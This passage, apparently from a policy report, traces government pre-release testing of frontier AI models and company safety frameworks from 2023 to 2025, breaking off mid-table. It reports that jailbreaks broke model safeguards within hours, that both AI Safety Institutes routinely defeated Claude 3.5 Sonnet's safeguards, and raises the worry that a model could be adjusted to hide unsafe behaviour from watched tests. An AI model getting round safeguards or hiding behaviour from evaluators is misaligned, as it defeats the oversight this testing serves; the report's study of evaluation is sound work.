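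Sunak made the promise public on 12 June, saying that the labs would give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes (UK government, *PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). Early access means seeing a model before the public does, but priority access could mean little more than a faster connection to a model already on sale. A week later it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). TIME reports that Sunak's staff were also still trying to work it out, because they had negotiated the phrase with the labs but none of the technical details.

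British negotiators then asked for the weights of the models. The companies refused because they had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and if they gave the weights to one government, others would ask, including undemocratic ones. British officials soon realized they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request, privately conceded that it had been a mistake, and decided that staying on good terms with the labs mattered more than pressing them.

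Tests over a chat interface ran on the companies' own computers, where employees could watch them. Some researchers worried that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of what became AISI, told TIME that testers could get around that limit by asking about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed laboratory advice about one can do the same for a dangerous one. This is a reasonable way to measure laboratory skill but a poor test of safeguards, since developers don't train their models to refuse questions about harmless viruses.

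### What the Bletchley statement promised

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. All 28 countries attending, including China, signed a general declaration on AI risks. Testing came up on the second day, when Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of ten countries, the European Union and nine developers. The developers were the seven original signatories of the White House commitments plus Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

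Britain deliberately left China, the second-largest AI power, out of that meeting, which produced the first international text on government testing. Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise the summit as Sunak's representative, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2023) that the British had planned from the start to limit the testing session to countries with shared values and long-standing security cooperation. He also gave as a reason that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

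The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, records that participants acknowledged developers' responsibility for testing their models. Governments recognised their "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate frontier models, before and after release, especially for risks to national security and public safety. They planned to build their own expertise, work towards shared standards and share results where it was safe.

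The statement does not contain the word "access", and the companies did not commit to hand over any model, for any length of time, or to act on the testers' findings. The governments' role applied to models "developed within their countries". Of the participating developers, only Google DeepMind had its headquarters in Britain, so on a strict reading most of the testing fell to the United States. The statement preserved the responsibilities of countries where companies release models, which gave Britain some basis for asking to test American models, but it did not oblige American companies to agree.

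British politicians described the result in stronger terms. Sunak said that governments and companies would "work together on testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". A minister told MPs that the summit had secured "Government-led testing pre-deployment of the models", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). When the committee asked Clifford whether the developers had agreed to provide full access, he replied that the statement committed them to access "consistent with pre-deployment testing" for extreme national-security risks. The statement contains no such commitment, though the companies may have said more in the room than the chair recorded. Clifford acknowledged that the agreement was non-binding and entered into in good faith, and that "in theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

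All nine companies that Britain invited joined the statement. By the reasoning in Spence's job-market model, this is little evidence of how careful each one was, because a company that planned to give testers nothing could accept the text as easily as one that planned to give them a month. The companies faced mild government pressure. They had good reason not to snub a prime minister at his own summit, but Britain had no law to use against them if they did.

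### Why a government should do the testing

Clifford gave the committee two reasons why companies could not test well enough on their own. First, they lack the secret knowledge of cyber and biological threats that some tests need. Second, OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor selling a chatbot, and Clifford expected much more pressure to release its successor early. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for the policy, added that companies should not be "marking their own homework", Sunak's phrase, and that the science of evaluation was so young that it needed public money.

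These are good arguments for an outside tester, but only the one about secret knowledge requires the tester to be a government. A nonprofit with guaranteed funding and access could satisfy the others. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, made a broader argument to TIME. She said that decisions about such a technology need a body that represents the public, and that only governments can legitimately claim to be one. But the British government also wanted AI companies to invest in the country, which gave it a reason to avoid offending them.

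When the investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to lead the British task force, its parent department employed only one AI researcher. At the summit, the government made the task force permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The government had put £100 million into the task force, and it promised to fund the institute at the 2024–25 rate each year until the end of the decade, as long as the need continued. The institute would not regulate AI, certify systems as safe or take responsibility for release decisions. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* acknowledges that the institute's work would depend on access to frontier systems, but says only that the government "will seek" the access that companies had pledged to the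 task force.

The United States announced its institute in the same week. Vice-President Kamala Harris spoke about it in London on 1 November, and the administration placed it in the Department of Commerce. Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pointed out that Harris expected the American institute to write technical guidance for regulators on matters such as watermarking and discrimination, and he suggested that Britain was falling behind. Mian answered that it was too early to say whether the British institute would do the same. TIME, however, puts the American institute's budget at about a tenth of the British one's.

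UK AISI began with models that were already on the market and published its first results in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). On a set of 101 microbiology questions, language models had improved from about 5% correct to 60% between 2021 and 2023. Working with a British company, Faculty AI, the institute found that simple prompts broke a model's safeguards immediately and that more sophisticated jailbreaks took a couple of hours. In a test of bias, a model recommended a career as a diplomat 93% of the time when told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, and 13% of the time when told that the parents were less affluent. In the second case, it usually suggested becoming a historian.

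AISI had shown some of this work to ministers and executives at Bletchley, and it admits that it meant to show a broad audience the state of the field there, not to present robust research. One of the cyberattack studies relied on experts' judgement and had no comparison group of people working without a model. AISI was still learning how to test models, but it was already acting as what Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm entrepreneur by making the case that governments should test them.

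### The American duty to report

Two days before the summit opened, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which placed binding requirements on companies. Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from any company developing or intending to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming.

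Until the department settled on a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report any computing cluster theoretically able to do 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the main threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days. At a third of that speed, it would take about five weeks.

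Probably no model on sale in October 2023 had needed that much computing, so the duty was aimed at the next generation. Clifford told MPs that GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train and that he expected the models of 2024 to have 10 to 100 times that investment. The scope of the White House commitments depended on how powerful a model was compared with others, while the order used a number that a company could calculate before training started. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, because a company with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model without having to report it.

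*What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) summarises the duty as a mandate on large developers to share their safety tests. The duty to test was much weaker than the duty to share. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had nothing to report. The four subjects closely match the risk areas in the White House commitments, except that they leave out bias and discrimination, so the order gave some legal force to categories companies had already accepted.

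The duty to report safety tests to the government took effect in late January 2024. Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies had agreed on categories of tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The reports could not ensure this, since each company chose its own tests and the order gave officials no power to stop a release.

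The legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed during the Korean War so that the president could direct industry to supply the military. Later presidents used it for the Trans-Alaska pipeline and for ventilators for Covid patients. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief from the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argues that Biden stretched the act too far. She writes that it exists to secure supplies of essential goods, whereas Biden used it to collect information about risks that had not yet appeared, partly for purposes such as preventing discrimination.

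Mehra does concede that Biden had a plausible source of authority. The act lets the president require reports and inspect records as needed to administer it, and gather information for studies of industry. Her objection therefore depends on whether the reports served national defence as the act defines it. That definition includes protecting critical infrastructure, so reports on cyberattacks are easier to defend than reports on bias. The biological tests are harder to classify. No court ruled on the question, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Glover notes in *What You Need to Know About the Biden-Harris Executive Order on AI*. The revocation ended the only American duty to report test results after about a year.

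### The dispute over access in 2024

In Britain, the labs had agreed in principle in a single meeting, but working out the terms took much longer. Clifford told MPs in November 2023 that the government was still negotiating access agreements with the three labs that had made their promise in May. He called the agreements "hugely complex" because of the commercial secrets, intellectual property and security involved. In February 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*, companies including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI pressed AISI to speed up its tests. They wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a flaw, both of which the Bletchley statement had left open. The government told the *Financial Times* that it would expect developers to act on any risks "ahead of launching", according to MSPoweruser's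 *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*, but the government had no way to make them do so.

That spring, *Politico* reported that the arrangement had largely failed. According to a summary in the AI Safety Newsletter, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving AISI time to test it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Politico* that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

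Clark's answer suggests that his company accepted government testing as a good thing to do when possible, but not as a norm that a responsible developer must follow. He called it "a nice idea", which is an odd way to describe an obligation, and he did not apologise for breaking a promise. But he also did not claim that governments had no business testing models, as someone who rejected the standard might have.

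AISI replied in May in its *Fourth progress report* (2024). Hogarth wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before release and had seen "real engagement from the leading companies", with more details to come. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later reported that AISI had tested before launch. Hogarth's account is compatible with *Politico*'s, since a company can negotiate for months without handing over a model.

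According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wanted the government to list the models AISI had tested before release and any changes developers had made or refused to make, and to name any company that had denied access. The MPs called denying access a breach of the "reported agreement" at Bletchley. As the word "reported" shows, their position was weak, because the published text did not mention access and the agreements that did were secret. Johnstone's interpretive communities argue about what a text requires, but outsiders could not read these agreements and so could not tell whether a company had broken its word.

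The companies' records differed, as far as the public evidence shows.

| Developer | Promised Britain early access, June 2023 | Joined the Bletchley statement | Pre-release access by spring 2024, according to *Politico* | Model that AISI tested before release, according to TIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gemini Ultra |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | o1 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
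| Meta | No | Yes | No | None named |

The form of access was one of several practical obstacles that help to explain the delays. Clifford's principle was that governments should at least be able to test a model in whatever way the public would use it. That meant access through a chatbot if the company sold a chatbot, with fine-tuning if customers could fine-tune the model, and with the full weights if the company planned to publish them. Companies can easily accept this because it gives testers nothing that customers will not have. But testers then usually lack a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which capability tests need. Irving acknowledged that with AISI's level of access, some experiments were possible only inside the labs.

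For security reasons, companies did not want to send their most valuable property to a government office, and the government did not want to put its secrets on a company's server. AISI also kept the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not game the tests. A company preparing a launch therefore had to give up time for tests without knowing what they would contain.

It was also unclear which government should take the lead. Most of the companies were American, the Bletchley statement gave the leading role to the country where a model was developed, and the American institute was new and small. If every government at the meeting had wanted its own test, a company would have had to arrange eleven tests before each launch. Britain chose to coordinate. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with the United States for their institutes to work together on tests, and in May AISI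 announced an office in San Francisco. Hogarth wrote that a network of institutes would make it "simpler for frontier AI companies to engage with countries".

Access then improved without any new law. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, about three months after Claude 3, and this time AISI had tested the model first. Anthropic allowed this before signing its agreement with the American institute in August, so it had not been waiting for its own government. The change fits Koh's account, in which repeated dealings turn a disputed demand into a routine. Embarrassment may also have helped, since the launch came weeks after *Politico*'s report and the MPs' criticism. The negotiations were private, so there is no way to tell how close the two sides already were to agreement when the report appeared.

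AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024). TIME counted at least three that it had tested before launch, so up to thirteen were already available to the public when tested. The government, by then under the Labour Party, did not answer the MPs until 10 January 2025, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI): Government Response* (2025). It said that it could not publish many details of AISI's work with developers because they were commercially sensitive, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It promised to give the institute a legal basis. Another law firm, Wiggin, reported that the government was still working to secure access agreements with frontier developers, some twenty months after the meeting in Downing Street.

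## Company safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments, 2023–2025

While British and American officials negotiated for access to unreleased models, developers were writing their own rules about when to test and how to act on the results. The White House commitments included red-teaming but did not specify what companies should do after a bad result. A safety framework is supposed to settle that in advance by committing the company to certain protections before it releases a model with dangerous abilities.

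### How a framework works

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect in May 2025 calls its first threshold for help with making weapons CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Anthropic chose this threshold because many more people could then cause the damage these weapons do, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

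Anthropic fully tests a new model if it has at least four times the effective compute of the last fully tested model, or if six months have passed, during which people will have found better ways to fine-tune and prompt the model. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in methods. If neither condition applies, Anthropic need not test further, although an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, may order it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the biological tests for Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much the model helped novices, tasks in obtaining pathogens, and a public set of questions about laboratory work.

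Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements in technique. If Anthropic can't show this, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold. This is probably the most demanding part of the policy, because trials with novices often give unclear results, which a company could otherwise interpret in its own favour.

A model past the threshold needs Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 protections, named after the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The safeguards on the released model must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security must prevent non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic must also check that the model doesn't need Level 4. Eight days after this version took effect, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model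 had crossed the threshold.

Each company decides for itself whether to release a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the process at each developer. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide after receiving one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then share their decision with the board and an outside oversight trust. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can decide without it, and the board can reverse their decision.

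Testing also has to happen early enough. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. It aimed for tests that would give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. In the worst case, a model would fall just short of the warning level at 1 unit of effective compute, and the next test would come at 4 units, still before the danger began at about 6. This margin does not help if the test cannot detect the dangerous ability at all.

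### From one framework to three

The idea of a company safety framework came from ARC Evals, a team later renamed METR. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023 and thanked the team for its advice. Anthropic (2023) said it hoped that competition between leading developers would become a "race to the top" if others adopted the standard. It later called its approach "exportable" and described the policy as a prototype for other companies. Finnemore and Sikkink's norm entrepreneurs, such as Dunant, also try to persuade others to adopt a standard, but unlike Dunant, Anthropic had a commercial interest in succeeding. It had promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and a pause would put it at less of a disadvantage if its rivals had made the same promise.

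The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before the Bletchley summit, it asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that they set risk thresholds in advance, commit to protections for each one, and be ready to pause. The government called this "responsible capability scaling", which was similar to the name of Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic welcomed the recommendation in a short reply, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and wrote that it wanted all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

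OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It graded a model's risk twice, before and after adding safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if the second grade was "medium" or lower, and would develop it further only if that grade was "high" or lower. A commentator on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI claimed to be adopting the framework on the day it was published, although its tests were only illustrative. Google DeepMind published its own framework in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit. That framework starts from the main ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities each would require, called Critical Capability Levels.

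The second and third companies to publish frameworks had at least one earlier framework to follow, and they changed its design. The British request came after the first framework and before the second, so the order of publication is about as consistent with government pressure as with imitation.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others were xAI; Mistral; Naver and Samsung from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu from China.

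The companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. They also promised to assess risks before deployment, which the numbered White House commitments had not required. They had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how they had chosen them, and describe what they would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The thresholds, protections and readiness to stop match the earlier British guidance, and a paragraph near the beginning of the Seoul text repeats the subjects of all eight White House commitments in the same order.

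The Seoul commitments did not specify how long tests should last, and companies had to consider results from outside testers and their home governments only "as appropriate". The commitments applied only to models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. A company behind the leaders could therefore argue that it had no frontier model, much as it could under the July 2023 White House commitments.

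The UK government's list of signatories had grown to twenty by its last update, on 7 February 2025, with the addition of Nvidia, Magic (an American start-up that builds coding models) and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve of the twenty have published frameworks: the first three companies, Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories published nothing similar.

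### Signs of copying

METR identified nine elements that recur across the frameworks, such as capability thresholds, security for model weights and conditions for halting development. The twelve frameworks contain an average of 7.4 of these elements. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contain all nine, while Cohere's contains four. All twelve cover safeguards, accountability and future updates. Nine have capability thresholds, and only seven include a commitment to elicit a model's full abilities during tests.

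This overlap is weak evidence of copying, because the Seoul text had asked for most of these elements. The absence of capability thresholds from the frameworks Naver, Cohere and Nvidia published is more surprising. It did not necessarily break their Seoul commitments, because the text allowed companies to define thresholds in other ways.

Wording is a better test. METR quotes the companies' biological thresholds side by side, and they have less in common than the headings suggest.

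| Developer | Whom the model would help | Baseline for measuring the help |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Someone with a basic technical background | Not stated in the threshold |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research and tools |
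| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology | Not stated |
| Microsoft ("high") | Someone with, for example, a science education, or an expert making a new weapon | Not stated in the threshold |

All six companies worry about people who could not make such a weapon without help, but their different baselines can lead to different decisions. Suppose a chatbot already on sale helps novices considerably, and a new model helps them just as much. OpenAI would count all of that help, because its baseline is 2021, before the chatbot existed. Amazon could argue that the new model adds nothing to what is already publicly available. xAI instead requires its model to answer fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions, which measures whether the model refuses rather than what it knows.

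*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "high" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would add to expected harm on a severe scale. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anterola and colleagues call the thresholds ad hoc and note that companies often check them with private tests that outsiders cannot repeat.

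Some phrases in Microsoft's framework look copied from Anthropic's. Among the dangers it was still studying, Anthropic listed "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" (attacks that combine flaws unknown to the software's maker) and "developing complex malware". It had used these phrases since October 2024, four months before Microsoft published its framework. Microsoft's "high" threshold for cyberattacks contains both phrases in the same order, although Anthropic had explained that it did not yet know where to set a cyber threshold. Microsoft also grades risk as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI had done since 2023.

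Magic's framework, published in July 2024, has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective compute scaling". Anthropic's 2025 policy uses almost the same words but omits "compute". Its 2023 policy had described automated AI research differently. Anthropic could have taken the phrase from Magic, a smaller company, or both could have taken it from a common adviser.

### How the ideas travelled

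METR is the adviser that the developers most likely shared. It helped Anthropic, has published two example frameworks, and offers support to any developer writing one. It also publishes the developers' policies side by side, so a company writing a new one can quickly compare their thresholds. OpenAI and Magic both use the term "autonomous replication and adaptation", which METR's staff introduced in 2023 for a model's ability to copy itself and gather resources.

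Ideas about safety frameworks also spread through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Anthropic writes that conversations through the forum helped it decide which abilities to prioritise, along with commissioned research and the views of experts and forecasters. In 2024 the forum published a list of the components of a framework, which Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could consult before they published their first frameworks in February 2025.

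People also moved between these organisations. Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic credits along with ARC Evals for the idea of a scaling policy, worked at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, and joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, and Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's alignment research, joined Anthropic in May 2024. These moves probably contributed to a common vocabulary, but they do not show who was responsible for any particular clause in the frameworks.

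### The same problem, or the same answer?

The frameworks may also resemble one another because the companies face the same problem. A chatbot that could coach an amateur through making a pathogen would be equally dangerous whichever company sold it. Any sensible manager would want to find out before release whether a model could do that, and would decide in advance how to respond. The varied wording of the thresholds supports this explanation, since companies that were merely copying one another would have had no reason to describe the same kind of amateur in six different ways.

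The argument explains why biology and cyberattacks appear on nearly every list, but it explains the rest less well. Nuclear power and aviation also have to prevent rare disasters, and risk managers there set limits that combine an accident's likelihood and severity. Stelling and colleagues found no AI company that did so. The companies resemble each other more than they resemble older industries with a similar problem. A defender could reply that thresholds based on ability are a reasonable substitute because nobody has the accident records needed to estimate such probabilities for AI. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the field has no stable scientific consensus, and DiMaggio and Powell expect managers to copy others in such conditions.

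Cohere's framework seems to reflect its business of selling models to other companies. It covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discrimination and insecure code. Cohere left out nuclear weapons and self-replication, saying that research on those risks lacked mature methods. Most of the other companies did not explain their exclusions.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas and gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Firm promises scored higher than promises to "consider" something. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three areas, and two more checked the results for consistency.

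| Developer | METR's elements, out of 9 | Overall score | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% |
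| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

The median score was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched the top scorer on each criterion would score 51%. The true figure should be somewhat higher, because the 28% they give as the maximum for risk analysis is OpenAI's score, and other companies beat OpenAI on several criteria in that area. For example, G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10% on describing how secure a dangerous model must be.

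Low scores are unsurprising when the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, but the differences between criteria are more informative. All twelve frameworks contain something that METR counts as accountability, yet the median score for governance was 20%, and seven companies scored zero for internal audit. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. The best governance practices, taken together, scored 75%, the widest gap between best practice and the typical company on any criterion, even though other industries offer plenty of precedents to copy. G42 promises an annual external audit, and few others came close. Companies adopted the headings much more widely than the demanding commitments, as one would expect if they mainly wanted to signal concern for safety.

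The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 24%, and the other six companies averaged 14%. As with the White House scores, the members are also the largest developers, so membership may explain little of the gap. G42 was the only company outside the forum to score above 16%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so G42's third place partly reflects how well SaferAI's advice matches its own scoring criteria.

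The scores measure what companies wrote, and companies may do more or less than that. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally report them. Stelling and colleagues also checked only whether a company had set a threshold, not whether the threshold was low enough to be useful.

### Looking for a tipping point

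Finnemore and Sikkink suggested that a norm rarely takes off before a third of the relevant actors have adopted it. Whether safety frameworks fit this pattern depends on which companies count as relevant. A narrow count of frontier developers might include the nine that Britain invited to Bletchley, and a wider one might include all twenty eventual Seoul signatories. A broad count of large developers might include 28 companies, made up of everyone who signed either the White House or the Seoul commitments, plus Alibaba and DeepSeek, which signed neither. Some of the 28, such as Palantir, are better known for other products.

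| Date | Frameworks published | Share of the 9 at Bletchley | Share of the 20 Seoul signatories | Share of the 28 large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| December 2023 | 2 | 22% | 10% | 7% |
| May 2024 | 3 | 33% | 15% | 11% |
| December 2024 | 5 | 33% | 25% | 18% |
| March 2025 | 12 | 78% | 60% | 43% |

In the narrow count, adoption reached exactly a third in May 2024, but none of the other six companies published a framework for the rest of that year. That delay before adoption jumped to 78% is evidence against a tipping point at one third. In the two broader counts, adoption passed a third only during the rush of early 2025, so reaching that threshold could not have caused the rush.

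A deadline explains the timing better than a cascade does. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks before the French summit in February 2025, and seven companies published around that date, although xAI's framework was still a draft. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this as a significant acceleration, with over half of the frameworks announced in 2025. But it counted at least twelve frameworks in November, the same number METR had counted in March. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) still counted twelve in September 2026, and by then companies had also begun to weaken their promises. In a cascade, the success of early adopters should draw in the remaining companies, but adoption stopped after the deadline.

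Counting signatures gives yet another adoption curve. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on a single day, at the invitation of two governments, and four more followed within nine months. Neither curve has an identifiable tipping point, and later adoption may not offer a clean test for one, because the European Union and California have since begun to require frameworks from the largest developers.

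## Governments test unreleased models, 2024–2025

Under the safety frameworks, each developer tested its own models and judged the results. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic also began giving unreleased models to the American government.

### What the two companies agreed to

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also work together on research into measuring and reducing risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with UK AISI.

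The memoranda were not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period, no right for the institute to publish its findings and no duty for a company to delay a release after a bad result. At the time, the government could use Biden's executive order to make developers of the very largest models report their own tests, but it needed a company's agreement to examine a model.

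After testing the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, UK AISI shared its results with the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the British testers must have had very shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access and its model card described the techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. The argument relies on what Anthropic left out, but it is reasonable.

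### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Both institutes ran their own tests on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Anthropic saw the first findings before releasing the model on 22 October 2024. The tests covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes published their findings four weeks after the release in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

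In the agent tests, the testers' software ran each command the model proposed and sent back the output with a record of all earlier steps, until the model solved the task or ran out of steps. Before the real tests, staff ran practice tasks, looked for failures caused by their own set-up, and changed the prompts and tools (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In the hacking tests, they gave a model ten attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if at least one succeeded, since a real attacker can also keep trying.

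The American institute tested the model's biology skills with 1,166 of the 1,967 multiple-choice questions in LAB-Bench, a public test of practical research skills that PhD-level biologists had also taken. The model scored well below the biologists on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, and about level with them on tables. It did slightly better than them on DNA and protein sequences when the testers let it run specialised software. None of these questions tested knowledge of biological weapons, which the institute left for future work. UK AISI kept its biological findings private.

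Both institutes bypassed the safeguards they tested. Most of the publicly known jailbreaks that the American testers tried worked, and the British testers, who also used jailbreaks of their own, could routinely defeat the safeguards. The institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other AI systems. Anthropic still released the model, and the published terms of its agreement did not prevent this. The institutes did not publicly object, and they warned in their report that its results should not be treated as a sign that any system is "safe or appropriate for release".

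### o1

OpenAI released its model o1 on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. This time they did not test safeguards, and the version they tested lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public one. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the American institute with its hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

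The early version of o1 often made mistakes when calling tools or formatting answers. The testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, but warned that a version better at using tools might score higher. In the full report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the British testers wrote that they did not have enough time to estimate the upper limit of the model's hacking ability.

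The institutes compared each model with others that were already publicly available. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with the earlier Sonnet, o1-preview and GPT-4o, and they compared o1 with the same three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test (institute) | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
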